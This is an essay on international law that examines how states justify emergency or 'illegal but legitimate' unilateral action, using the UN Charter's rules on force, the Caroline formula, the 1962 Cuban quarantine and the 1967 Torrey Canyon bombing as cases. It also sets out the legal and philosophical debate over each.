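# Necessity, emergency and "illegal but legitimate" unilateral action in international affairs

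## The ban on force between states, and what "legal" and "legitimate" mean

International law forbids states to use force against one another except in narrow circumstances. States have nonetheless used force outside those circumstances, or broken other international obligations, and claimed that an emergency justified it. Sometimes they have relied on legal doctrine. At other times they have more or less conceded the breach and appealed to morality. Commentators call this second kind of action "illegal but legitimate", a phrase that became widely used after NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Such action is unilateral if whoever takes it lacks permission from the body entitled to give it, so even a whole alliance can act unilaterally.

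### The rule and its two exceptions

The modern ban dates from 1945, when the founding states signed the Charter of the United Nations. Article 2(4) bars every member from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban covers force in general, whether or not a state calls it war, and contains no exemption for good motives.

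Lawyers agree on two exceptions, and most also accept that a government may invite foreign troops onto its territory. The first exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The victim may respond alone or with the help of others, must report to the Security Council at once, and may continue until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Unwritten law also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. The Cambridge lawyer Paddeu, in *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness*, stresses that self-defence is part of the definition of the ban, so a state that lawfully defends itself commits no breach for the law to excuse.

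The other exception, Security Council authorization, is much broader. Under Article 39 the Council can act on any "threat to the peace", which need not be an armed attack or even the prospect of one. If it considers that sanctions would not be enough, it can use military force under Article 42. The Charter therefore allows action against dangers that are still years away, but the Council's fifteen member states decide whether to take it.

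A decision to use force needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. A "no" from any of the five defeats a resolution even if the other fourteen members support it, although by long practice an abstention does not. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself or a friendly state. Article 53 bars regional organizations from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorization, so states cannot lawfully avoid a veto by acting through one.

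In November 1950 the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) set up a procedure for cases where disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from doing its job. The Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, can then meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. These may include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not if there is only a threat. Under the Charter, a recommendation on peace and security needs a two-thirds majority, and it does not oblige any state to act. The Charter also requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council, which leaves room to doubt whether an Assembly vote can make lawful a use of force that Article 2(4) would otherwise forbid. The resolution's preamble states that the Council's failure "does not relieve Member States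 of their obligations", so on this view a veto does not entitle any state to act alone.

### The *Caroline* and the meaning of "imminent"

Article 51 covers an attack that "occurs". The argument over whether a state may strike just before it is attacked is older than the article, and lawyers usually trace it to the destruction of the *Caroline*, a small American steamer, in 1837. Britain then ruled Canada and faced a rebellion there. Rebels, most of them US citizens, held an island on the British side of the Niagara River, and the *Caroline* carried men and munitions to them. On the night of 29 December, a British-Canadian party crossed to the American shore, where the ship was moored, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. The raiders killed at least one American.

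The quarrel flared up again in 1840, when New York authorities arrested a British-Canadian for his alleged part in the raid. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its men had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive". For this raid, that meant showing that a warning to those on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the vessel would not have sufficed. Webster repeated the passage in 1842 to Lord Ashburton, Britain's special envoy, who accepted the principles and replied that the facts satisfied them, though no court ever decided whether they did.

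Webster's sentence became the standard formula for imminence, but its legal authority is weak. *Docking the Caroline* (Green, 2006) reviews the objections. Governments of the time relied on a much looser idea of "self-preservation", which Britain had invoked when it attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Letters between two states could hardly bind all the others, and states made little use of the formula for most of the next century. Some commentators deny that the raid was anticipatory, because the ship was already supplying the rebels. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, has instead classed the episode as a plea of necessity, a state's defence that breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Green concludes that the formula is not in itself today's law but remains a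 very useful tool for understanding it, which is probably right.

The formula helps to separate anticipatory force, which meets an attack that is about to happen, from preventive force, which meets a danger that may arise later. Governments often treat the two as the same. ("Pre-emptive" is best avoided, since writers use it for either.) *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, accepts anticipatory force only when the other side has readied its weapons for immediate attack and has decided to launch one. Its example is Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967, though historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. A government would be using preventive force if it bombed a half-built weapons plant across the border because the plant might arm a hostile neighbour in five years,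 even though nobody there had prepared an attack or decided on one.

Anticipatory and preventive force also differ in legal standing. Anticipatory force is contested. Vidmar (2015), in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, reads Article 51 as excluding it, while its defenders argue that an older right survived the Charter. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has avoided taking a position. Preventive force without Security Council authorization has a weaker legal basis, and Chatham House treats it as ruled out. The distinction matters partly because other governments can look for massed troops and fuelled aircraft, but have no comparable way to check a forecast of what a rival will want to do in five years. The attacker is not much better placed to check it.

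### When a breach is also a proposal

Much of this law is customary, meaning that it arises from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as legally required or permitted. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets the test as a general practice "accepted as law", and lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. Practice without acceptance is not enough. Governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but this is not customary law because none of them thinks it is a legal duty. Articles 2(4) and 51 now reflect customary law too, as Paddeu notes, so a state that left the UN would still be bound by the ban on force.

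No legislature can amend customary law. It changes when states depart from it and other states accept the departure, so a breach is hard to classify on the day it happens. Suppose a government sends troops to stop a massacre abroad, without authorization, and declares that any state may do the same. If others follow over the next decades and call their own interventions lawful, the first one will look like the start of a new exception. If they protest, it was just a violation. On Green's account, a single incident can start a rule, but the rule's legal force comes from the acceptance that accumulates afterwards. The acting state's own justification also matters. A government that pleads self-defence on thin facts has not challenged the rule, because it claims to be obeying it.

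A few rules are much harder to change. No state may depart from a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), even by agreement. Orakhelashvili notes in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC* that this definition comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An agreement between two states to invade a third would therefore be invalid, unlike an agreement to waive each other's customs duties. In July 2022 the International Law Commission (2022) asked the General Assembly to take note of its conclusions on how to identify such norms and on their legal consequences. According to the United Nations record, Hungary's representative named the prohibition of aggression as one such norm in the debate that followed. She added that the content of these norms could shift slightly over the decades, and that the conclusions gave no guidance on how to review the norms.

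Lawyers disagree about whether all of Article 2(4) is peremptory or only the ban on aggression, the gravest form of breach. Self-defence is compatible with peremptory status in either case, because the rule by definition permits it. The definition includes no emergency exception, so adding one would mean modifying the rule. Under the Vienna Convention, only a later norm of the same rank can modify a peremptory norm, so a handful of sympathetic governments could not make the change.

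### Justified, excused, legitimate

A hiker caught in a snowstorm breaks into a locked cabin to stay alive. Hardly anyone would want to punish her, but the law could let her off for two different reasons. It may treat the break-in as justified, and therefore lawful, because her life matters more than the lock. Or it may excuse her, which means the break-in was unlawful and wronged the owner, but she deserves less blame for it or none. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this distinction in a 1956 lecture that Vidmar takes as his starting point. When we offer a justification, we accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad, whereas when we offer an excuse, we admit that the act was bad but do not accept full responsibility.

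The hiker may have to pay for the door whether she had a justification or only an excuse, but the difference matters in other ways. If she had a justification, an owner who was inside should not have pushed her back into the snow, a companion could rightly have helped her force the lock, and the next hiker in the same storm may do what she did. If she had only an excuse, the owner kept the right to shut her out, and the next hiker must make her own case.

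Vidmar applies the distinction between justification and excuse to the use of force. Self-defence and Security Council authorization are justifications. Humanitarian intervention, meaning force used in another state without its consent to stop mass killing or comparable abuse, could at most be excused, and he thinks the same may be true of anticipatory force. He uses the lawyer Vaughan Lowe's example of drivers who speed to hospital in an emergency. A legal system can exempt them, in which case more people will speed, or it can keep the limit for everyone and decline to prosecute deserving drivers. The second approach appeals in international law because excusing one use of force need not weaken the rule in later cases. Vidmar concludes that excused force does not count as state practice towards a new exception in customary law.

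This argument has two weak points. The first is that someone has to judge each excuse, and Vidmar concedes that the international system has no central court with compulsory jurisdiction to do so. In practice other governments judge, and they have interests of their own. The second is that these governments seldom make clear whether they are forgiving an act or approving it. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do little to clarify the difference, because they list justifications and excuses together, including the plea of necessity, as "circumstances precluding wrongfulness".

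Legitimacy is separate from both, and the word has two senses. In one sense, an act is legitimate if it is morally justified. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese applied this standard to Kosovo. In a passage that Vidmar quotes, he wrote that resort to force was justified from an ethical viewpoint but contrary to international law. People can also use the moral standard to criticize the law itself. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the legal scholar Susan Marks remarked that if a few more votes in the Security Council would have made the war legal, perhaps something was wrong with international law.

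In the other sense, an act is legitimate if others accept it as rightful. Evidence of acceptance can be sought in the votes, speeches and silences of governments and publics. Acceptance need not match morality or law. Chatham House found no available legal justification for the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, yet reported only limited condemnation at the Security Council's emergency session, where Iran's own record dominated the debate. Such silence is poor evidence even of acceptance, since a government may keep quiet because it dislikes the target or fears the attacker. Someone who calls an unlawful act legitimate may therefore mean either that it was right or that other states put up with it.

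Although aspects of it are disputed, self-defence is a right that a state exercises for itself or for an ally that has asked for help. The harder cases involve a state that claims to act for people who never appointed it, such as a threatened population abroad, a region, or sometimes the whole world. The question in these cases is when, if ever, one actor may break the rules in an emergency on behalf of others.

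## The Cuban quarantine of 1962 and theories of acting outside the law

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned from aerial photographs that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. After his advisers debated whether to bomb the bases or blockade the island, he chose a blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October and called a "quarantine". Kennedy's proclamation, *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962), banned missiles, bombers, warheads and their supporting equipment, but not food or fuel. From 24 October the US Navy could stop any ship heading for Cuba, search it and send it elsewhere. Its crews could use force only in self-defence or against a ship that disobeyed, and only as much as necessary.

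Soviet ships with military cargo turned back. Colman (2019) reports in *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* that the navy detained and inspected only one vessel, the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered ship under Soviet charter. By 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and unofficially committed to withdrawing American missiles from Turkey. The quarantine continued until 20 November while the two governments argued about Soviet bombers.

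The legal difficulty was obvious at the time. Cuba had consented to the missiles, as Turkey, Italy and Britain had consented to American ones, and US officials never denied its right to do so. Stopping other countries' ships on the high seas in peacetime was even harder to defend. On 19 October the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1962) acknowledged that considerable authority supported the view that a blockade presupposes a state of war. The United States had taken that view itself when Britain and Germany blockaded Venezuela in 1902. Kennedy did not want to declare war, because he expected a declaration to increase the pressure on him to attack the bases. Calling the blockade a "quarantine" was partly a way round this problem. Richard Gardner, of the US mission to the UN, objected privately that renaming a blockade could not justify it.

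### Chayes and the regional argument

Abram Chayes, the State Department's chief lawyer, became the main public defender of the quarantine. His deputy, Leonard Meeker, had drafted the legal theory. *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (Bauer, 2018) reconstructs the theory from their writings and government records.

Meeker began with the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual-defence pact among the American republics. Article 6 lets members respond jointly to any "fact or situation that might endanger the peace of America", so they did not have to find that an armed attack had occurred. On 23 October the Council of the Organization of American States (OAS), acting under the treaty, recommended that members take whatever measures they thought necessary, including armed force, to stop further Soviet military supplies from reaching Cuba. Mora, the OAS secretary-general, sent the resolution to the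 UN in his *Letter Dated 23 October 1962 from the Secretary-General* (1962).

The next obstacle was Article 53 of the UN Charter, which bars regional bodies from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. Meeker replied that only compulsory measures count as enforcement, and the OAS had only recommended force. He cited the Council's handling of OAS measures against the Dominican Republic in 1960, which Council members had never agreed to treat as enforcement. He later added that vetoes had disabled the Council, so it would not be surprising if its power to stop others from acting had shrunk too.

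That left the question of whom the OAS could bind. Chayes argued that the Rio Treaty still bound Cuba, although the OAS had expelled its government in January 1962. The Soviet Union had never joined the treaty, and Chayes could answer only that the effects of a regional measure could not be "hermetically sealed". Quincy Wright, an American international lawyer, objected that a treaty cannot reduce the rights of a state outside it. The objection seems decisive, and it applies equally to Lebanon, which was also outside the treaty.

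In his 1974 book on the crisis, Chayes conceded that his reading of Article 53 was "drastically" narrow and that there was a reasonably good argument on the other side. In September 1962, before anyone had found the missiles, he had treated an OAS blockade as enforcement action that needed the Security Council's authorization, which the Soviet veto made impossible to get.

Before the missiles were discovered, the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that international law would permit "relatively extreme measures" to end or prevent such a threat. Chayes nonetheless avoided pleading self-defence because he thought it would signal that national discretion rather than law governed the matter. The plea would also have been hard to support on the facts. Lord Dilhorne, the British government's senior law officer in the House of Lords, observed that the quarantine seemed designed to stop a threat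 from becoming imminent. In the terms used earlier, it was preventive rather than anticipatory force.

Chayes claimed that law had constrained the decision "substantively, but not decisively". Bauer is more sceptical of law's influence. Meeker received his assignment on 18 October and had until seven that evening to finish it. By then the president's advisers had narrowed the options to an air strike or a blockade. Nobody asked him whether the United States could lawfully use force at all. Kennedy told congressional leaders that if the OAS refused its support, he would have to mount an illegal blockade.

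### Acheson and the right of self-preservation

Dean Acheson, who had been President Truman's Secretary of State, advised Kennedy during the crisis. In April 1963 he told the annual meeting of the American Society of International Law that the propriety of the quarantine was not a legal issue. He said, "The survival of states is not a matter of law," and argued that no law could destroy the state that created it.

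Acheson also said that the Soviet Union had challenged the "power, position and prestige" of the United States, and that law does not deal with such questions. This claim is much broader than an appeal to survival, since states fairly often lose prestige and survive. The word "survival" can also be used to defend many other interests, including a politician's own. Colman quotes Kennedy as saying that the missiles would embarrass him in the November elections.

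Dean Rusk (1976), who was Secretary of State during the crisis, later answered Acheson in *Reflections on War and Peace, Collective Security, and the Snapping Hounds* with a companion sentence: "In a nuclear world, the survival of nations may depend upon law." He agreed with Acheson's later remark that everyone had been lucky in 1962, but thought that governments could plan to be lucky. That luck included an episode on 27 October, recounted by Leys (2020) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, when US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried nuclear torpedoes. The submarine's officers had lost contact with Moscow and had to decide whether they were under attack. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to a launch. Acheson's argument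 leaves out the danger that an emergency measure itself creates, which any appeal to survival has to take into account.

Acheson was reviving an old doctrine. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that a nation has a duty to preserve itself, and therefore a right to whatever its preservation requires, as long as the means are not unjust in themselves. He thought a neighbour's growing power justified war only if there were also signs that the neighbour meant to do harm.

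Vattel could probably have accepted the quarantine as a precaution, since the Soviet Union had moved the missiles in secret and given false assurances. But he would also have had to accept Cuba's reasons for hosting them. The United States had organized an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and historians who have read the Soviet sources now give more weight to Khrushchev's claim that he wanted to protect the island. Both sides have a right of self-preservation, so that right cannot settle which of them had to give way.

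Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes how states stretched the doctrine in the nineteenth century to justify preventive strikes and interference in their neighbours' internal affairs. On the conventional view, the *Caroline* principles limited this right and the UN Charter then replaced it. The article suggests that the right survived and may have re-emerged in the 2026 attack on Iran. Part of its evidence is a single paragraph by the International Court of Justice.

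That paragraph comes from *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an advisory opinion of July 1996. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war. In paragraph 97, however, the judges wrote that they could not definitively conclude whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on the formal conclusion containing this reservation, and it passed on the casting vote of the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. In an attached declaration, he called it foolhardy to put the survival of a state above the survival of mankind.

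Some readers find a permission in paragraph 97, and Judge Guillaume argued in a separate opinion that states remain free to act where the law gives no guidance. But the paragraph supports very little of what Acheson wanted, because it concerns a state already acting in self-defence and leaves open which weapons that state may use. The judges also held unanimously in the advisory opinion that a nuclear threat or use is unlawful if it breaches Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. The United States suffered no armed attack in 1962 and did not rest its legal case on self-defence, so the paragraph would not have helped it.

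### Who decides that there is an emergency

Philosophers wrote about rulers who act outside the law long before the UN Charter. The usual starting point is still chapter 14 of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which defines "prerogative" as a ruler's power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". Locke argued that rulers need this power because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything, and because strict obedience to a rule can sometimes do harm. For example, when a row of houses is on fire, it may be right to pull down an innocent man's house to stop the flames from spreading.

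Prerogative rests on trust, and the people tolerate it as long as the ruler uses it for their good. If they and the ruler disagree, no judge on earth can decide between them, and the people are left with what Locke called an appeal to heaven, which in practice meant resistance. Locke also warned that good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors cite the powers the people allowed those princes to use.

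With respect to Americans, Locke's theory would have covered Kennedy's decision to act without a declaration of war. He hardly needed it, since Congress had resolved on 3 October to stop any threatening military build-up in Cuba by whatever means necessary, including arms. But Locke's theory did not justify his action against the *Marucla*. In Locke's example, the ruler pulls down the house of a subject who, along with his neighbours, has entrusted the ruler with power. Neither Cubans nor Lebanese shipowners had entrusted Kennedy with power, and Locke thought separate commonwealths were in a state of nature towards one another.

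The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that who decides matters more than any trust placed in them. *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, an extreme peril in which a ruler suspends the ordinary law. No legislator can list such perils in advance, so someone has to decide both that one exists and what to do about it. Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, thought that liberal constitutions merely hid this person.

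Schmitt would have found Kennedy's remark about an illegal blockade revealing. The president had decided, and the OAS vote gave his decision a legal form. But Khrushchev was also making decisions, and neither man was sovereign over the other. Schmitt's later work suggests how he might have dealt with this. In 1939 he used the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning of 1823 against European encroachment in the Americas, as a model for a world divided into regions, each with a leading power that keeps outsiders away. The quarantine fits that model closely. But Meeker advised Rusk that the doctrine gave the United States no special legal rights in the hemisphere, and American officials left it out of their legal case.

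The French sociologist Raymond Aron, in *International Law* (1962), reached a similar position without Schmitt's politics. He wrote that a small country might have a right to choose socialism, but not to acquire missile bases and alter "the balance of terror". He called a quarantine against such bases legitimate, and force too as a last resort. He meant legitimate by the standards of great-power politics. Those standards may describe 1962 accurately, but they give a Lebanese captain no reason to obey other than the threat of force.

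### Walzer's two conditions

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer tried to define how bad an emergency must be before it can override a basic moral rule. He borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and required the danger to be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, which excludes ordinary defeat. His central case is the British bombing of German cities, which he thought defensible while a Nazi victory looked close and Britain had no other way to strike back. He condemned the bombing that took place after the danger had receded, which was most of it. He also held that leaders who order the killing of innocent people remain guilty of it even in a supreme emergency.

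A nuclear attack on the United States would certainly meet the second condition, but the first is more doubtful. American analysts estimated that the Cuban missiles would add over 40 per cent to the first salvo the Soviet Union could fire at the continental United States, but this increase in capability did not show that an attack was imminent. Colman dismisses the idea that the Soviets were poised to launch as "mere hyperbole".

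Walzer designed supreme emergency to judge the deliberate killing of innocents, and turning back missile parts is much less grave, so he would not necessarily condemn the quarantine. The two conditions are more useful for judging what Kennedy might have done next. They would have ruled out destroying Havana, for instance, however alarming the missiles were.

Walzer saw that nuclear weapons strained his first condition. In a later chapter he wrote that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition and that deterrence was a way of coping with it. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben generalized this worry in *State of Exception* (2003), which argues that emergency rule has tended to become a normal technique of government. His starkest example is Hitler's decree of February 1933 suspending civil liberties. The Nazis never repealed it, so legally their whole regime was a twelve-year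 state of exception.

The quarantine lasted four weeks, which counts against the idea that every emergency measure becomes permanent. However, Kennedy had set no end date. The quarantine was to continue until the offensive weapons had gone, and that timing depended on the other side's cooperation. Agamben's objection applies to the reasoning as well as to the measure, because if hostile missiles within range amount to an emergency, both superpowers were in one for decades.

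### Breaking the law in order to change it

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *From Nuremberg to Kosovo* (2001) that an illegal act can sometimes be right because it improves the law. Powerful states can block treaties that would reform the law, and some of international law's greatest improvements began with conduct of doubtful legality, such as the Royal Navy's campaign against foreign slave ships. Reformers who break the law bear a heavier burden of justification when the existing system is fairly just or when they violate one of its most basic rules. Their case is stronger when the act is likely to bring a large improvement, above all in the protection of human rights.

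The quarantine was partly an attempt at legal reform, at least in retrospect. Meeker told the US ambassador to the UN in November 1962 that the United States had "made some unexpected new law". On Buchanan's approach, it matters what the new rule allowed. If regional bodies may use force unless the UN objects, Moscow could use the rule too. Harlan Cleveland, who ran the State Department's office for international organizations, warned that the Soviet Union could rely on it to turn the Warsaw Pact on a member that was "striving for freedom". Australian officials saw a risk that, if Australia ever accepted American offensive weapons, the Soviets could blockade it and call that a quarantine too.

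On this evidence, the quarantine does badly as a legal reform. It protected the security of states rather than basic rights, and its principle would have helped whichever power dominated a region. Buchanan's test does not settle whether the quarantine was justified as a single act. Meeker resorted to something like a defence of it as a single act in 1963, when he described the case as one decided on its own facts. But a government cannot easily claim both that it made new law and that its reasoning applied only once.

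### Ratification without a world public

The legal scholar Oren Gross argues in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that government lawyers should not stretch the law to cover emergencies, because later governments inherit the stretched reading. Under his "extra-legal measures" model, officials may break the law if they believe a catastrophe requires it, but they must openly admit what they have done. The public then either ratifies the act, for example through re-election, a pardon or a law protecting the officials from liability, or rejects it and punishes them. Because officials cannot know in advance which will happen, they have a reason not to break the law unless the need is real.

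Gross's model gives stronger grounds for criticizing Chayes than Kennedy, because any state that has a regional organization's support and faces a Security Council veto can reuse the narrow reading of Article 53. To meet Gross's conditions, Kennedy would have had to tell the public, and not only congressional leaders, that the quarantine might be illegal. He would also have had to disclose the commitment on the missiles in Turkey, since the public cannot properly judge the risks that led to a settlement without knowing its terms.

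American voters could judge Kennedy, but it is much harder to say who could have judged him on behalf of everyone else. In the Security Council, the Soviet Union could veto approval of the quarantine and the United States could veto condemnation of it. The United States submitted a draft resolution demanding the removal of the missiles, but Chayes later admitted that it had no chance of passing. US officials did not use the General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* procedure because they doubted that they could win an impressive enough majority. The OAS came closest to ratifying the quarantine, in a vote the day after Kennedy's broadcast. But Cuba had no vote, and Colman cites the historian Barton Bernstein's view that American aid helped to produce the result.

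States judge one another's acts afterwards through protest, support or silence, but Gross's theory requires a public that can punish, and no combination of governments could have removed Kennedy from office or put him on trial. British government lawyers doubted the legal case for the quarantine, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament that this was not the moment for "the niceties of international law". He needed the American alliance and was not free to condemn the quarantine.

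The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects the idea that governments should ever act outside the law. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that legislators, judges and officials can design controls for emergencies, such as specialist review bodies that see secret evidence. He warns especially against "grey holes", in which legal controls exist but are too weak to restrain anyone. He thinks these are worse than an open absence of law because they make unchecked power look lawful.

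The OAS vote looks rather like a grey hole, since Kennedy was ready to go ahead without it. But the quarantine was not entirely lawless, because the published list of banned goods and the limits on force gave ships' captains some idea of what to expect. Llewellyn Thompson, a former US ambassador to Moscow, had advised that the Soviets would be more likely to respect a blockade with a legal basis, so the effort to provide one may have had practical value even if the legal argument was poor.

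Brunson MacChesney (1963), an American lawyer, also wanted to keep such cases within the law, but by reading self-defence broadly. He noted that critics of that reading conceded that threatened states would act anyway, and that their responses would then be "either outside or above the law". This is a fair objection, but a broad right that no one polices is close to what Dyzenhaus fears. Dyzenhaus relies on courts and review bodies that can check a government. Neither superpower had to answer to such a body in 1962, so his approach runs into much the same difficulty as Gross's. It still has one advantage here, because if the law sets out in advance what an emergency plea must prove, other governments can at least compare the plea with the facts, even when they can do nothing to the state that made it.

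## The Torrey Canyon bombing of 1967 and the plea of necessity

Five years after the Cuban quarantine, Britain bombed a foreign ship outside British waters, and no government protested. The *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker 297 metres long, ran onto the Seven Stones reef off Cornwall on 18 March 1967. Over the next twelve days it lost its whole cargo of about 119,000 tonnes of crude, according to ITOPF's *TORREY CANYON, United Kingdom, 1967* (1970), a case record from the shipping industry's spill-response body. The ship had a Liberian flag, a Bermudian owner and an Italian crew (Federal Court of Australia, *Ships that Changed the Law*). British Petroleum, in which the British government held shares, had chartered it.

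Prime Minister Harold Wilson explained the decision to Parliament on 4 April (Hansard, *Oil pollution the Torrey Canyon*). The best course would have been to pump the oil into other tankers, but the ship's pumps were out of action, no large enough tanker could safely get near, and a spark could have ignited the gas on board. An explosion did kill the salvage team's captain. The government therefore backed an attempt to refloat the ship on the spring tides, until gales broke it in two on 26 March and in three the next day.

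Naval aircraft bombed the wreck on the afternoon of 28 March to set the remaining oil alight, and further attacks over the next two days burned almost all of it. Wilson called the decision "a great gamble". Attempts to ignite a floating slick had just failed, and if the oil in the ship had not caught fire either, the bombs would have released up to 90,000 more tons into the sea.

Wilson offered almost no legal defence of the bombing. On the high seas in peacetime, a ship normally answers only to the state whose flag it flies, so Britain needed either Liberia's consent or a legal ground for acting without it. Wilson told MPs that the reef lay outside British territorial waters and that this "did not and has not deterred us". When one MP asked in writing what thought the government had given to the legal implications of bombing the ship, Wilson only referred him to the statement and to a White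 Paper published that day (Hansard, 1967).

Ministers had been more careful at first. On 20 March the Defence Secretary told the Commons that the government could not set fire to the ship until its owners agreed. On 10 April Keith Joseph, speaking for the opposition, contrasted this with the government's "almost boastful indifference to the law". Joseph accepted that a government may go outside the law when the national interest justifies it (Hansard, 1967), but he wanted a parliamentary committee to establish what the law was, so that the next government would know when it was breaking it. A Labour MP, Elystan Morgan, suggested that bombing a wreck was a totally different matter from bombing a ship. That may explain why ministers stopped talking about the owners' agreement once the hull had broken up, though the wreck still had an owner and still lay outside British waters.

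Other governments had little reason to complain. The ship was registered in Liberia but was already a wreck when Britain bombed it. Oil was reaching the coast of northern France, whose forces had helped Britain deal with the slicks, and American airmen helped to clean Cornish beaches. Britain then took the legal problem to the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organisation, the UN's shipping agency. In 1969 states agreed a convention that lets a coastal state act on the high seas against "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution after a shipping accident. The coastal state must normally consult the flag state first, keep its measures proportionate, and pay for damage caused by excessive measures.

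This sequence resembles Oren Gross's model of action first and ratification later, except that Britain never admitted breaking the law. It also produced a better result than the quarantine, because the states that wrote the convention replaced one government's improvisation with a rule with limits.

### How an unpleaded defence became a precedent

The International Law Commission adopted a first draft of a rule on the plea of necessity in 1980 and the final version, Article 25, in 2001. Its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) cites the *Torrey Canyon* as one of about ten episodes that support the rule. Another is a Russian decree of 1893 that banned sealing in part of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to wipe out the herd.

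The commentary concedes that Britain advanced no legal justification. It relies instead on the absence of protest and on Britain's insistence that the danger was extreme and other means had failed. This is weak evidence of customary law, because Britain did not say that it was exercising a right, and governments that stayed silent may simply have been glad that Britain had burned the oil.

Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, presses a similar objection against Article 25 as a whole. According to the Commission's commentary, states and tribunals in the cases it collects had accepted the plea in principle "or at least not rejected" it. Sloane considers this a weak basis for a rule of custom. He also finds the authorities circular. In 1997 the International Court of Justice declared the plea customary law, citing only the Commission's draft, and in 2001 the Commission cited the Court.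 In 2004 the Court applied Article 25 as custom, again without examining what states had done.

Sloane is probably right about how the rule acquired its authority. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only commended them to governments' attention. But states now plead Article 25 and tribunals apply it as law, so in practice the argument is now about what the article requires.

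### What a state has to prove

Article 25 is worded in the negative. A state may not plead necessity unless its act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation in question, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea fails if the obligation itself excludes it or if the state contributed to the situation.

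The Commission declined to list *essential interests*, because whether an interest is essential depends on the circumstances. States have invoked the plea to protect the environment, the safety of civilians and their own existence, and the interest may belong to the international community rather than to the acting state. Few would deny that the coast of Cornwall was an essential interest. Financial interests are harder to justify as essential. In 1912 an arbitral tribunal rejected the Ottoman Empire's excuse for paying a debt to Russia late, because paying the relatively small sum of 6 million francs could hardly have endangered the empire's existence.

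A *grave and imminent peril* must exist objectively. A government's fear that something might happen is not enough, however sincere, because the acting state is not the sole judge. The Commission allows for some scientific uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Britain would have had little difficulty meeting this condition, since oil was already coming ashore in March 1967.

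Because the act must be the *only way*, any lawful alternative defeats the plea, even if it costs more or is less convenient. This includes action through other states or an international organization. Canada faced this objection after it seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* on the high seas in 1995 to protect fish stocks. Spain argued that an international fisheries organization to which Canada belonged already governed the area. The International Court found that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not decide who was right.

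This condition partly reverses the criticism that the government faced at home over the *Torrey Canyon*. The press and the opposition asked why it had waited ten days to bomb. Had it bombed on the second day, while salvage experts were still hopeful, a lawful alternative would have been available and the plea would have been much weaker. Joseph thought the government should at least have prepared to burn the ship while it waited, and that criticism still holds, because preparing would have broken no rule. Article 25 does not specify, however, how likely the act must be to succeed. Bombing was the only way left to protect the beaches, but nobody could be sure beforehand that it would work.

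The condition about other states' essential interests requires that the interest at risk outweigh the competing ones on a reasonable assessment, not merely in the opinion of the government that wants to act. Liberia's interest in a broken hull was slight, but the comparison would have been much closer if the bombing had sent burning oil towards Brittany.

Finally, a state cannot plead necessity if its own contribution to the emergency was substantial rather than incidental. Critics complained that Wilson's government had ignored warnings, including an earlier spill from another tanker and a Commons debate in February. A tribunal might well treat poor preparation as incidental when the immediate cause was a ship hitting a charted reef. Cases are harder when years of government policy helped to produce the crisis.

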